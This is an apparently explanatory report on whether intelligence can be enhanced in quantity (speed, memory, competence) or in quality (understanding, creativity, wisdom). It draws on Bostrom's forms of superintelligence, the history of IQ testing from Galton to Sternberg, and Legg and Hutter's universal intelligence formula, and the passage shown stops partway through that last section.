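# Faster, better connected, or wiser? Quantitative and qualitative enhancement of intelligence

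## What it means to have more intelligence or better intelligence

A person who learns to read ten times faster without losing comprehension has more of an ability they already had. A person who reads at the same speed but notices that two fields with different vocabularies study the same problem has gained something different, because they can apply results from one field to the other and ask questions that neither field was asking. In ordinary speech, both people have become more intelligent. Discussions of how to enhance minds or build more capable machines also often describe both changes as greater intelligence, and much of the disagreement is about whether enough of the first gain will produce the second.

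The study of understanding is an example of two fields working on one problem. Many information theorists and machine-learning researchers identify understanding with data compression, which means describing the same data in fewer symbols. The mathematician Gregory Chaitin summed this up as "comprehension is compression". Philosophers wrote about understanding in terms of grasping connections and giving explanations, and gave compression a marginal place at most. Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *Why We Care About Understanding*, argued that the two literatures describe different sides of the same phenomenon. Someone who read both literatures ten times faster would have had more chances to notice this, but might still have missed it.

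*Quantitative enhancement* gives a mind or group more of what it already has: speed, memory, effort, skill at set tasks, connections or copies. *Qualitative enhancement* enables a mind or group to do a kind of thinking it could not do before in practice, however much time it had.

### Amounts and kinds

Quantitative enhancement can increase speed, competence or connectivity. Competence here means skill at tasks whose goal and marking scheme are already fixed, such as an exam or a game of chess. Connectivity is the number and capacity of the links that carry information between parts of a brain, between people, or between people and machines. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) lists six advantages of digital over biological intelligence that grow with computing power: faster input and output, faster internal processing, larger working memory, the ability to move between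 computers, exact copying, and high-bandwidth sharing of experience. All six are quantities or ways to increase them.

The qualitative side includes understanding, integrative creativity and wisdom. Understanding is a grasp of how facts depend on one another, good enough to explain, predict and handle unfamiliar cases. Integrative creativity produces something new and useful by joining ideas from separate areas or by recasting the problem. Wisdom is good judgement about what to aim for and how to act when the problem is ill-defined, values conflict and no method guarantees an answer. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, as quoted on the website organism.earth, describes it more briefly as "the ability to get the important things approximately right". Psychologists have their own theories of wisdom and can test part of what those theories describe.

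It is an open question how far quantitative improvements in intelligence lead to qualitative ones. Torres (2010), in *On Why It Might Be Wise To Think More About Wisdom*, discussed the philosopher Sharon Ryan's four conditions for wisdom: extensive factual and theoretical knowledge, knowing how to live well, success in living well, and very few unjustified beliefs. A better memory plainly helps with the first condition, but it is much less obvious whether it helps with the second. Torres concluded that greater intelligence may be necessary but not sufficient for wisdom.

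Faster input and output could even hinder the development of better intelligence. Neil Lawrence, whose argument Genewein and colleagues report, points out that people process far more information in their heads than they can take in or pass on. This limit forces them to build deep internal models of the world and of each other, along with layers of abstraction that let them plan and communicate in few words. A machine with very fast input and output has less need for these models and abstractions, so it may never develop them. Training on human writing seems to give machines some of these abstractions, though Genewein and colleagues leave open whether that is enough.

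### Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) classifies minds far beyond the human level along similar lines. Trazzi and Yampolskiy quote its definitions in *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (2018). A speed superintelligence "can do all that a human intellect can do, but much faster". A collective superintelligence consists of a large number of smaller intellects whose overall performance, across many very general domains, far exceeds that of any current cognitive system. A quality superintelligence is "at least as fast as a human mind and vastly qualitatively smarter".

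The third definition uses the word it is supposed to explain, and Bostrom clarifies it by analogy. Humans can do intellectual work that other animals could not do even if they thought faster. Some people who function well in general cannot recognise a simple tune, even with extra time. A quality superintelligence would have roughly the same kind of advantage over ordinary people that ordinary people have in these two cases.

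*Superintelligence 5*, a post on this chapter from the online forum LessWrong's 2014 reading group on the book, compares improving intelligence to improving as a baker, who can bake a cake faster, bake more cakes, or bake better cakes. The post adds that collective intelligence looks more like a means than a separate way of being better, since a group is useful because it finishes sooner or produces something its members could not produce alone. Collective intelligence suits work that can be divided into parts, but it requires communication that a single fast mind avoids. Bostrom notes, in a passage also reproduced on organism.earth, that his definition does not imply that a more collectively intelligent society is wiser.

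In an early version of *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1997) defined a superintelligence as an intellect that far outdoes even the most gifted people in almost every area, including scientific creativity, "general wisdom" and social skill. His 2014 book defines it as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". The newer wording may still cover creativity and wisdom, but it no longer names them, and a reader can easily take it to mean a higher score on everything. *AI as IA* (2025) says that superintelligence is usually explained this way, as more of the same general human intelligence.

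Bostrom holds that the three forms of superintelligence differ in direct reach, the tasks each does well from the start, but have the same indirect reach, because any of them could eventually build the others. Drawing on one of the book's notes, the reading group raised a more basic doubt about whether quality is anything more than speed. A Turing machine is an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape according to simple rules. As far as anyone knows, it can carry out every computation that any computer can. A patient human with enough paper and time could follow those rules by hand, and so carry out any computation that a quality superintelligence can.

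One participant said that a person with an unlimited computer would still have to work out what to run on it. Another noted that a much faster search through possible designs or theorems could look exactly like a jump in quality. In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter (2012) holds that a speed explosion is not necessarily an intelligence explosion, but concedes that the boundary between speed and intelligence is hard to draw. The definition of qualitative enhancement includes the words "in practice" because of this difficulty. Without them, a human with endless paper and patience would already count as able to do every kind of thinking that amounts to computation, leaving little to enhance except speed.

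### Understanding, knowledge and competence

Of the three qualities, understanding has the most developed philosophical account, which begins by distinguishing it from knowledge. In Queloz and Beckmann's example, a novice driver may know to pull over when the temperature gauge is in the red. A mechanic knows that fluid circulates through the radiator to cool the engine and that a faulty thermostat can block the flow. The mechanic can therefore predict which repair will work, while the driver has only a rule and can't work out what to do in cases it doesn't cover. Knowledge can consist of isolated true beliefs. Reasoning is active but can be abstract and not tied to any particular subject. Understanding combines the two by organising knowledge of a subject so that a person can draw new conclusions from it.

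Separating understanding from competence is harder, and some philosophers don't try. Robert Brandom holds that understanding is practical mastery, so a mathematics student should practise the moves until they come reliably rather than wait for a feeling of insight. Philipp Koralus likewise says that competence is what matters in the notion of understanding, for both people and AI.

Queloz and Beckmann reply that competence is a property of behaviour, while understanding is a property of how a mind is organised. Achilles succeeded in battle largely through reflexes, strength and endurance, whereas Johannes Kepler succeeded in predicting the planets almost entirely because he grasped the shape of their orbits. Two students may earn the same marks even though one has memorised the answers, and the difference shows only when they face a new problem. Nobody can watch a doctor or a pilot in every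 possible situation, so people ask them for an explanation or pose a what-if question. On this view, the concept of understanding arose as a quick proxy for robust competence, which holds up in unfamiliar conditions.

Brandom or Koralus could answer that explaining a principle and handling a what-if question are also performances, so every test of understanding is a test of some wider competence. This seems right about what counts as evidence of understanding. The remaining disagreement is about why one person's success carries over to new cases and another's does not. The practical implication for judging an enhancement is broadly the same on both accounts: a higher score on a familiar test should be distrusted.

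What, then, is the organisation that makes the difference? For Queloz and Beckmann it is a mental model that preserves the relations within a subject and so allows prediction. Compression follows, because nobody needs to store separately what they can predict. Suppose someone must report every hour whether it is raining, which takes 24 symbols a day. If they discover that each cold front brings six hours of rain, they can report the hour at which the rain starts and any exceptions. In symbols, a model M compresses data D when

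L(M) + L(D|M) < L(D)

where L is length in bits. The first term is the cost of storing the model, the second is the cost of whatever the model fails to predict, and the right-hand side is the cost of the raw data. Understanding is deeper when the model is more compact, more accurate on new data, and applicable to more of it. Tycho Brahe recorded where the planets were. Kepler reduced two decades of those records to three laws, and Isaac Newton found laws that covered the planets together with moons, comets and falling bodies on Earth.

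Data can be compressed without being understood. A stenographer could shorten Brahe's catalogue by abbreviating its recurring terms and learn nothing about the heavens. Kepler's laws also shorten the catalogue, but they do so by using patterns in the motion of the planets rather than in the notation. Queloz and Beckmann therefore call compression the shadow of understanding and deny that the two are identical.

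*Beyond World Models* (Gupta and Pruthi, 2025) challenges the idea of an internal model in another way, using Douglas Hofstadter's imaginary computer made of dominoes, which tests whether a number is prime. Given the number 641, a certain domino never falls. A model that tracks every domino will predict this and trace the cause to neighbouring dominoes that did not fall either, but a person wants the explanation that 641 is prime. Queloz and Beckmann's measure handles this case fairly well, since a rule about divisors is much shorter than a record of every domino and holds for every input.

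Gupta and Pruthi's second case is harder to explain as compression. Henri Poincaré observed that someone can check each step of a proof and still not see why the steps come in that order. It is less clear what data someone would compress by grasping the proof's strategy, though later proofs that use the same idea are one candidate. Defenders of internal models can always add abstract ideas and purposes to the model, but Gupta and Pruthi object that this makes the theory harder to refute.

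The same division appears in arguments about machines. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a framework in which a system can have understanding on an ability-based account, because it behaves well and passes benchmarks, but lack it on a model-based account, because its internal representations are poor. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (Freeborn, 2026) takes the model-based side and holds that a system that merely memorises its training data does not understand. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) looks for the difference inside the networks, and reserves the term "principled understanding" for cases where a network stops relying on memorised facts and forms a compact circuit that connects them.

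A machine might also understand things in a form that people cannot use. Human understanding tends towards a few principles that fit in memory, partly because people have to show what they understand to earn trust, and have to teach it through speech, which conveys information slowly. Queloz and Beckmann's argument here is close to Lawrence's point about the bottleneck. They expect that systems under pressure only to predict accurately will develop "opaque understanding", which is highly predictive but too complex for anyone to pass on.

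### Four levels of gain

The cases that follow range from intelligence tests to stimulant drugs and AI mathematics. To compare them, this report uses four levels of gain.

1. The same result sooner. In 2026 an AI-assisted project moved Bun, a program of about 500,000 lines, from one programming language to another in under two weeks. Genewein and colleagues cite it among the feats that falling costs could make commonplace.
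2. A better result on a set problem. Genewein and colleagues also cite AI systems that found faster algorithms for multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. People had already posed the problem and knew what would count as an improvement.
3. A new integration or recasting. Newton brought the fall of bodies on Earth and the motion of the planets under the same laws.
4. Better judgement of ends and of one's own limits. A manager whose two colleagues are in dispute sees that they need to be able to work together again more than they need a verdict, and asks someone else to mediate because both of them distrust the manager.

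Each case is judged by the highest level at which there is good evidence of a gain, and by whether the lower levels improved without the higher ones. The levels are a tool for comparison, not an established scale. They have no units, and a gain can occur at the fourth level without gains at the other three.

The levels can overlap. A participant in the discussion of *Superintelligence 5* distinguished two ways to improve an algorithm that finds approximate answers. Making it 10% faster speeds up every problem by the same amount, while making its answers more accurate suddenly makes some problems solvable that were not before. This is roughly the difference between the first and second levels, but extra speed can also improve accuracy, as when researchers run more trials of an experiment to reduce their error. A comparison therefore has to state whether the time allowed stayed the same. The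 second and third levels can also overlap. A proof of an old conjecture is a better result on a set problem, and it is also a new integration only if it joins areas that mathematicians had kept apart.

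## The intelligence test: how human intelligence came to be measured as an amount

An intelligence test turns a person's answers to a set of problems into a number, such as an IQ of 110. Because these numbers put people in order, it is natural to suppose that people with higher scores have more of some single thing. Between the 1880s and the 1920s, psychologists built the tests without first identifying what that thing was. They found that the results followed regular patterns, but they continued to disagree about what the scores meant.

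### From reaction times to mental ages

Francis Galton, an English scientist who studied heredity, made the first large attempt to measure differences in mental ability. At an exhibition in London in 1884, he tested thousands of visitors for eyesight, hearing, grip strength and reaction time (the delay between a signal and the response). According to Eysenck (1987), in *Thomson's "Bonds" or Spearman's "Energy"*, Galton thought of general intelligence as a biological property and therefore looked for physiological signs of it. If clever people have quicker nervous systems, timing their reactions should identify them without giving them problems to solve.

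The early results were discouraging. When Clark Wissler gave simple tests of this sort to students at Columbia University, he found no appreciable relation between their scores and their marks.

The French psychologist Alfred Binet used harder and more varied tasks. He and Théodore Simon wanted to identify Paris schoolchildren who needed special teaching, and in 1905 they published a set of problems that called on memory, learning and reasoning. Guilford (1967) notes in *The Nature of Human Intelligence* that Binet was a respected experimental psychologist who drew on laboratory findings for his test material. Binet added a scale, grouping the problems by the age at which ordinary children could solve them and giving each child a mental age.

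The examiner found the highest age at which a child passed every test, then added a fifth of a year for each harder test the child passed. A child who passed all the tests up to age seven, three of those for age eight and two of those for age nine had five extra passes, and so a mental age of eight. Later testers divided mental age by actual age and multiplied by 100 to get an intelligence quotient, or IQ. A ten-year-old with a mental age of twelve had an IQ of 120.

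Two children could reach the same mental age by solving different problems. Binet could accept this because, on Eysenck's account, he regarded general intelligence as only the average of several partly independent abilities. His scale gave an amount, but he did not claim that it measured a single thing in the child's mind.

### Spearman's general factor

The British psychologist Charles Spearman did make that claim. In *General Intelligence* (1904), he compared boys' standing in four school subjects with their musical ability and with their ability to tell two nearly identical tones apart. He reported the results as correlations, which are 1 when two measures rise and fall together perfectly, 0 when they are unrelated, and negative when people who are high on one tend to be low on the other.

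| | French | English | Mathematics | Pitch | Music |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classics | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| French | | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.57 |
| English | | | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| Mathematics | | | | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| Pitch | | | | | 0.40 |

Every correlation is positive, and they mostly shrink towards the right and the bottom of the table. Spearman's explanation was that each activity draws on one general ability, now known as *g*, together with a specific ability that matters for that activity alone. In modern notation, a boy's standing in subject *i* is

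x_i = a_i g + s_i

where a_i is how heavily the subject depends on *g* and s_i is the specific part. If x and *g* are on standard scales and the specific parts are unrelated to *g* and to each other, the correlation between subjects *i* and *j* is simply a_i × a_j. This makes a prediction that anyone can check. Take the correlation of Classics with some third subject and divide it by the correlation of English with the same subject. The third subject cancels out, so the answer should always be the same. For French, pitch and music the ratios are 1.24, 1.22 and 1.24. Mathematics fits less well, at 1.09.

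Spearman also corrected for errors of measurement, which make two abilities look less closely related than they are. If each ability has been measured twice, the correlation between the two measurements shows how reliable they are, and the correction is

true r_pq = observed r_pq / √(r_pp × r_qq)

Spearman tested this correction on target shooting. A man and a woman fired at the same series of numbered bands, and the numbers they hit correlated at only 0.52. The man's results correlated with each other at 0.74 and the woman's at 0.36. The corrected figure is 0.52 / √(0.74 × 0.36), or about 1, as it should be, since both had aimed at the same targets. Using such corrections, Spearman estimated that *g* accounted for 99% of the differences between boys in Classics, 74% in mathematics and 49% in music. These figures are less exact than they look, because he had no repeat measurements for some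 of his sensory tests and had to guess the size of the errors.

Psychologists before Spearman had started from a notion such as attention or imagination and then looked for its effects. Spearman measured first and put off asking what *g* was, arguing that physicists had studied electricity in the same way. This is a reasonable way to begin a science, but it also let people use the number for decades without settling whether it stood for speed, understanding or something else.

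When he returned to the question, his answer was more qualitative than his method suggested. His book *The Nature of "Intelligence"* (1923) includes among its principles the "eduction" of relations and of correlates. To educe a relation is to see how two things are connected, such as that "hot" and "cold" are opposites. To educe a correlate is to take a relation and one term and find the other. For example, someone given "tall" and the idea of an opposite arrives at "short". Analogy problems and pattern puzzles require both steps. Seeing how things are related is close to what the previous section called understanding, so a test with many such problems does require some understanding. But whoever wrote the test has already chosen the relations and knows the answers. The score is the number of these relations a person found, so a higher score is a better result on set problems, which belongs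 to the second level of gain.

Spearman also thought of *g* as an amount of something. Science News' *Essence of g* describes his belief that it tapped a "mental energy" available for any task. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed that the correlations between tests could arise without any such energy. If the mind contains a vast number of small, independent "bonds", and each test draws on a random sample of them, two tests will tend to correlate because some bonds will be in both samples. If one test uses a fraction p_i of the bonds and the other uses p_j, their expected correlation is √p_i × √p_j, which is the same product rule as before. Eysenck, who favoured Spearman's theory, conceded that the two theories make the same predictions about test scores. A single number can therefore summarise test results very well even if no single ability produces them.

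### Thorndike's quantity hypothesis

The American psychologist Edward Thorndike also explained ability by large numbers of connections, and he used the idea to explain the difference between higher and lower thinking. *Edward Lee Thorndike* (Woodworth, 1952) traces this to his experiments on animals in the 1890s. Thorndike shut a kitten in a slatted box with a loosely bolted door and put a piece of fish outside. The kitten tried many useless things before it happened to move the bolt. Over repeated trials, the useless actions faded and the right one came sooner. Thorndike saw this as a gradual strengthening of the connection between a situation and a response that had succeeded, without any moment of insight. Monkeys learned faster, but he thought they formed the same sort of connections more easily, and that people differed from monkeys in the same way.

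Thorndike at first opposed the idea of general ability. In what he called transfer experiments, he trained people intensively on a narrow task, then tested them on a wider range of tasks, and found that little of the improvement carried over. He concluded that most abilities are specific. The only general ability he accepted was the ability to form connections.

By 1927 this had become a theory of intelligence. In *The Measurement of Intelligence*, Thorndike, Bregman and colleagues hypothesized "that quality of intellect depends upon quantity of connections". On this view, reasoning is the same process as simple association but takes more connections. An able person has more connections, and subtler ones, but nothing different in kind. If the hypothesis is right, every qualitative enhancement of a mind is ultimately quantitative, and enough additional connections will produce any kind of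 thinking.

As evidence, the book compared tests of higher thinking with tests of simple association in groups that included 100 university students and 126 fifth-grade pupils. If the two kinds of thinking have the same cause, it reasoned, people who are good at one should be good at the other. This is weak support, because two abilities can go together without being the same process. Reading and arithmetic do, for example, because both depend on schooling and health. A way to count the connections would help more, but no one had one in 1927.

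Sudden insight, when a person sees a problem in a new way and immediately finds the solution, is hardest for the hypothesis to explain. In his obituary *Prof. Edward L. Thorndike* (1949), Thomson noted that critics had attacked Thorndike's psychology as mechanistic for this reason. He agreed that it was perhaps a little crude, and added, "But it works." A defender could say that connections build up unnoticed until one more completes the pattern. This resembles the suggestion from the reading group on Bostrom's book that a much faster search might look exactly like a jump in quality.

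Thorndike and his colleagues admitted that, for the best existing tests, "just what they measure is not known". They also doubted mental age as a unit. A child whose mental age rises from four to six has not necessarily gained as much as one who goes from six to eight, and by one of the best tests the average 25-year-old had a mental age of about fourteen. To address these problems, they devised a new scale with equal units and a true zero, using sentence completion, arithmetic, vocabulary and following directions. According to Woodworth, it placed a three-year-old more than halfway from zero to the peak of adult ability.

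The new scale separated three things that ordinary tests mix together: how hard a task a person can manage, how many tasks they can manage at a given difficulty, and how fast they work. After correction for error, the correlations between the first two were close to 1. In 82 adults and 81 schoolchildren, speed on easy problems had an average corrected correlation of only a little under 0.5 with the hardest level reached. Thorndike and colleagues called this much too low for speed to serve as a measure of intellect, and advised testers to give speed little weight.

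Despite this, Thorndike continued to believe in measurement. "All that exists, exists in some amount and can be measured", he had written in 1918, and he came to include human values. Late in life he rated more than 450 American cities as places for good people to live, using an index of 37 statistics on health, education and other matters. The index could rank cities only after Thorndike had decided which statistics made a city good, and that decision was a judgement about ends. Designers of formal measures for machines later faced a similar choice about which tasks to count.

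### How much of intelligence is speed?

Galton's idea returned in the second half of the twentieth century, with better clocks and larger samples. Eysenck reported correlations above 0.60 between quite short reaction-time tests and IQ, after allowing for the narrow range of ability in some samples. He was a committed supporter of Galton's approach and was writing in *Mankind Quarterly*, a journal with a poor scientific reputation.

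Pooled results are much lower. Leah Sheppard and Philip Vernon (2008), in *Intelligence and Speed of Information-Processing*, combined 172 studies with 53,542 participants and found an average correlation of about −0.24. It is negative because people with higher scores tend to have shorter reaction times. Squaring the correlation shows that about 6% of the variation in one measure is associated with variation in the other. The relation is real and consistent, but weak enough that many quick people can have low scores and many slow people high ones.

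Eysenck used reaction times to attack the theory of bonds. In a set of tests for American air crew, a simple task of telling signals apart and responding quickly depended more on *g* than tests of reading comprehension or arithmetical reasoning did. Such a task seems unlikely to need more bonds than reading does. However, he also reported that, among eight reaction-time tests, those that took people longer correlated best with IQ. Thomson's theory would predict this, since more complex tasks should draw on more bonds.

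Schirner, Deco and Ritter (2023), in *Learning how network structure shapes decision-making for bio-inspired computing*, cite evidence that people who train their processing speed improve on the tasks they practised but not on others. If speed were the cause of intelligence, the benefit should have spread. The results so far resemble what Thorndike found in his transfer experiments more than a century ago.

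### High scorers who take longer

Schirner and colleagues also tested directly whether intelligent people think faster. They used data on 1,176 healthy adults from the Human Connectome Project, a large American study of the brain. The participants had taken two short tests of processing speed and an untimed reasoning test of 24 pattern puzzles that grew steadily harder. The researchers also had an estimate of each person's *g*.

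People with higher *g* were faster on the speed tests, with correlations of 0.25 and 0.43, but slower on the puzzles. There, *g* had a correlation of 0.50 with the typical time taken to reach a correct answer and 0.72 with the puzzle score.

The test stopped after five wrong answers in a row, so better solvers reached more of the hard puzzles, which take everyone longer. That could have explained the result, so the researchers compared times on each puzzle separately. High scorers gave correct answers sooner than low scorers on the first eight puzzles, but took longer on the other sixteen.

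A second explanation is harder to exclude. The analysis counted only correct answers, and people who can't solve a multiple-choice puzzle sometimes guess right, often quickly. These lucky guesses would make low scorers look fast on the hardest items. Persistence could also play a part, because people who refuse to give up spend longer and get more right. High scorers do spend more time on hard problems, but this doesn't show that low scorers would do as well if they slowed down.

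To look for a mechanism, the team built a computer model of the brain of each of 650 participants. Each model had 379 regions, connected according to scans of that person's nerve fibres. Each region had one population of cells that excites others and one that inhibits them. The researchers adjusted the balance of excitation and inhibition on every long-range connection until the model's functional connectivity, the pattern in which activity in different regions rises and falls together, matched that in the person's brain scans. Correlations between the two averaged above 0.97.

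They then attached a small decision-making circuit, modelled on areas at the front and towards the back of the brain. Two groups of cells compete, one for option A and one for option B. Each group receives evidence for its option, excites itself and suppresses its rival. The first to reach a set rate of firing determines the model's choice. The evidence slightly favours A, so a choice of B is an error.

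The result depended on the background signals that the circuit received from the rest of the brain. When these were strong and poorly synchronised, one group tended to reach the decision threshold before much evidence had built up. When they were weaker and more synchronised, the competition lasted longer and the right option won more often. Synchrony could help because a random fluctuation that reaches both groups at once favours neither, so the difference between them reflects the evidence. Weaker input also made the circuit's working memory harder to overwrite. This helps in a puzzle where a person must hold one partial result while working out another, but it is a handicap in a task that requires quick switching.

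The evidence linking these simulations to real people is much weaker than the story suggests. Average functional connectivity did not measurably correlate with *g* (r = 0.02) and correlated only slightly with time spent on the puzzles (r = 0.13). The strong correlations in the paper, such as 0.77 between puzzle scores and the models' accuracy, come from averages over groups of people and from one chosen pairing of brain regions. Of the 90 pairings the team tried, 57 reproduced the link between higher scores and slower decisions, but only 19 reproduced the link between scores and accuracy. Schirner and colleagues acknowledge that a model with thousands of adjustable parameters may capture just one of many mechanisms that fit the data.

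The behavioural result is the stronger half of the study, and it is evidence against speed as the measure of a good mind. It is weaker evidence against measuring intelligence as a quantity at all, since time spent and synchrony are also amounts, though neither has a single value that is best for all purposes. The researchers recommend being able to switch between fast and slow processing to suit the problem, which requires recognising which problems are hard.

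### Why the single number won

Intelligence tests were already widely used by the time Thorndike listed their faults. Spearman (1927), in *The Abilities of Man*, credits Binet with turning laboratory work into something that teachers could handle and the public believed it could understand. The First World War spread the tests further. As Thorndike (1920) recounts, the US Army gave psychologists the job of matching men to posts and promoting officers on merit. They tested nearly two million men. Interviewing that many men was impossible, but a clerk could mark a printed test with a key and turn the total into a letter grade.

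Meanwhile the experts could not agree on what they were measuring. Spearman describes an American symposium at which fourteen leading authorities tried to define intelligence. Nearly all their definitions differed widely, and nobody tried to reconcile them. He contrasts this with people's hopes for the tests, which included using them to decide who could become a citizen and even who could have children.

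Reliability also favoured the tests. In his 1904 paper, Spearman estimated that common sense, as other people judged it, depended almost entirely on *g*, and that mathematics depended on it considerably less. Yet he advised against relying on an impression of how bright a child seemed, because the child's rank in the arithmetic class was a more dependable sign. Impressions vary much more from one judge to the next than arithmetic marks do. An institution that has to defend its decisions will tend to choose the more consistent measure, even if the other is closer to what it wants to know.

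The best argument for the tests is that they predict later achievement. Ian Deary and colleagues (2007), in *Intelligence and Educational Achievement*, followed more than 70,000 English children from a test at age eleven to their national exams at sixteen. General intelligence at eleven correlated at 0.81 with overall exam achievement. It accounted for 59% of the differences in mathematics results and 18% in art and design.

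Correlations with performance at work are lower and less settled. Frank Schmidt and John Hunter (1998) estimated the correlation between general mental ability and job performance at 0.51, a figure that employers and psychologists cited for decades. Paul Sackett and colleagues (2022) argued that earlier researchers had overcorrected for the narrow range of people who get hired, and reduced the estimate to 0.31. Even at 0.31, a test helps an employer choose among many applicants. The *Introduction to the Special Section on Cognitive Abilities* (2004) reports wide agreement that *g* is at the top of a hierarchy of abilities, and adds that measuring more specific abilities improves long-term predictions.

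Intelligence tests predict exam success better than they predict anything else. This is strong evidence about competence, but much weaker evidence about whether high scorers ask better questions or choose better aims, because exam marks barely reflect those things.

### Sternberg's objection

The American psychologist Robert Sternberg spent much of his career studying that gap. From the 1980s he argued that IQ tests measure analytical ability but miss two others that people need to succeed: creative ability, for coping with new situations and producing ideas, and practical ability, for getting things done in a particular setting. He illustrated this with students he had taught. One, whom he called Alice, had excellent test scores and could take apart anyone's argument, but struggled to come up with research ideas of her own. Another, whom he called Barbara, had much weaker scores but was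 full of good ideas. He later added wisdom, which he described as using one's abilities for a common good by balancing one's own interests against those of other people and the wider community.

According to Indiana University's profile of Thorndike, he had already argued that standard tests measured only "abstract" intelligence, and had called for separate tests of mechanical and social intelligence. Sternberg went further and tried to build such tests. To measure practical ability, he and his colleagues described situations at work, asked people to rate possible responses, and compared their ratings with those of experts. In the Rainbow Project, published in 2006, students wrote captions for cartoons, told stories and judged how to handle everyday problems. Their scores, combined with those from the SAT, the American college admission test, predicted first-year college grades better than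 SAT scores alone.

Critics replied that Sternberg was measuring much of *g* under other names. Nathan Brody (2003) reanalysed results from one of Sternberg's tests and found that the analytical, creative and practical scores correlated with one another and with ordinary measures of intelligence. Linda Gottfredson (2003), in *Dissecting Practical Intelligence Theory*, objected that many studies of practical ability used students at selective universities or people in managerial jobs. Such people differ little in *g*, so *g* would seem unimportant among them even if it mattered greatly in the general population. She also pointed out that *g* had a long record of predicting performance across many kinds of work, which no test of practical ability could match.

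Eysenck objected instead that Sternberg's broad notion of intelligence included personality and motivation, and that a scientific concept should not mix so many causes. This may be a good reason to keep the word "intelligence" for something narrower, but it does not refute Sternberg's observation that Alice lacked something that mattered in her work, whatever psychologists call it.

The critics have the stronger argument about measurement. Sternberg did not show that his three abilities are separate in the way his theory requires, and a new test that overlaps heavily with *g* has to be worth its cost. But a correlation between creative ability and *g* does not make them the same thing. Ability in Classics and music also correlated among Spearman's pupils, but they were not equally good at both, and Spearman mentions that the best musician in the school was far from the top intellectually.

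Wisdom is the hardest of Sternberg's additions to test in this way. The designer of a pattern puzzle knows the right answer in advance, but a dispute between decent people who want incompatible things may have no agreed answer. The tester then has to rely on a panel of judges, and a person wiser than the panel could lose marks for disagreeing with it.

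## A formula and a puzzle test for machine intelligence

An IQ score compares a person with other people, which makes it a poor scale for machines. One machine may perform many orders of magnitude better than another, and the comparison group changes whenever someone releases a new model. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, computer scientists who later worked at Google DeepMind, therefore proposed an absolute scale in *Universal Intelligence* (2007) for anything that can act, from a fly to a robot. They had collected about 70 definitions of intelligence, looked for common features, and concluded that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments".

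### Success in every possible environment

In their framework, an environment repeatedly sends an agent an observation and a numerical reward, and the agent responds each time with an action. In one of their examples, a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads and keeps the coins if the guess is correct. With fair coins, the best policy is to guess one every time. If the coins are heavily biased towards heads, an intelligent player notices after some rounds and starts to guess two.

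An agent's universal intelligence is the sum of its results in all environments, with more weight on the simple ones:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

- Υ (the Greek capital upsilon) is the agent's universal intelligence, a number between 0 and 1.
- π is the agent. Formally, it is a rule that gives the probability of each possible action, given everything that has happened so far.
- μ is an environment, a rule that gives the probability of each observation and reward.
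- Σ means a sum over all environments that a computer could simulate and that never pay out more than 1 in total reward.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in environment μ.
- K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it. A long random string almost always has high complexity, because no short program will produce it.

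The term 2^(−K(μ)) halves an environment's weight for every extra bit of complexity. There are infinitely many environments, so they cannot all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter chose these weights to express Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. For example, someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 expects 10 to come next. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits the first four numbers equally well but gives 58 as the fifth. An agent that prefers simple explanations will tend to do well in simple environments, where most of the weight lies.

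Suppose there were only three environments, with complexities of 2, 3 and 5 bits.

| | 2 bits | 3 bits | 5 bits | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.03125 | |
| Agent A's expected reward | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.3375 |
| Agent B's expected reward | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.256 |

Agent A has the higher score, even though only agent B can do the most complex task, which it does perfectly. B's success on that five-bit task adds about 0.031 to its total, the same amount it would gain by raising its reward in the simplest environment from 0.6 to 0.725. A single 20-bit environment has a weight of about one in a million, so a talent for one hardly affects the score. General skill at complex tasks still counts for something, because there may be a great many environments of that length.

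Legg and Hutter welcome this result in the case of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion. Deep Blue would score below a very basic program that keeps a table of which actions have worked well, because that program can learn a little in almost any environment, while Deep Blue can only play chess. This seems right for narrow skill, but less clearly right for someone who is clumsy at most things and makes a great discovery in one complicated field. The discovery would add almost nothing to that person's score unless it also helped elsewhere.

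The weights are the most disputed part of the definition. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the link between intelligence and good decisions in many environments, but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. This objection has some force, because Occam's razor is advice about what to believe and does not imply that skill in simple environments matters more than skill in complex ones. Guessing coin tosses is much simpler than diagnosing illness, but few people would give it more weight when judging a mind. Legg and Hutter also concede that the ranking of two agents can change with the choice of reference computer, the machine for which the programs are written.

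No one can calculate the score exactly either, because no general method exists for finding the shortest program that describes something. Legg and Hutter suggest testing agents on a large random sample of environments instead. Legg and Veness (2011) took up the problem in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* and noted that building a practical test from the definition is not straightforward.

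### A quantity that is not speed

Universal intelligence is a single number that does not measure how fast an agent computes. The environment waits for each action, so an agent that takes a century over every move gets the same score as one that makes the same moves in a second. Legg and Hutter defend this by imagining a rat that learns and solves problems as well as a person. They argue that nobody would call the rat more intelligent than the person just because its brain was smaller. They would even accept an agent that looked up every action in an impossibly large table of prepared answers, if the answers worked.

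The score depends on how quickly an agent learns from experience. An agent that needs a thousand rounds to notice that the coins are biased will miss rewards that a quicker learner collects.

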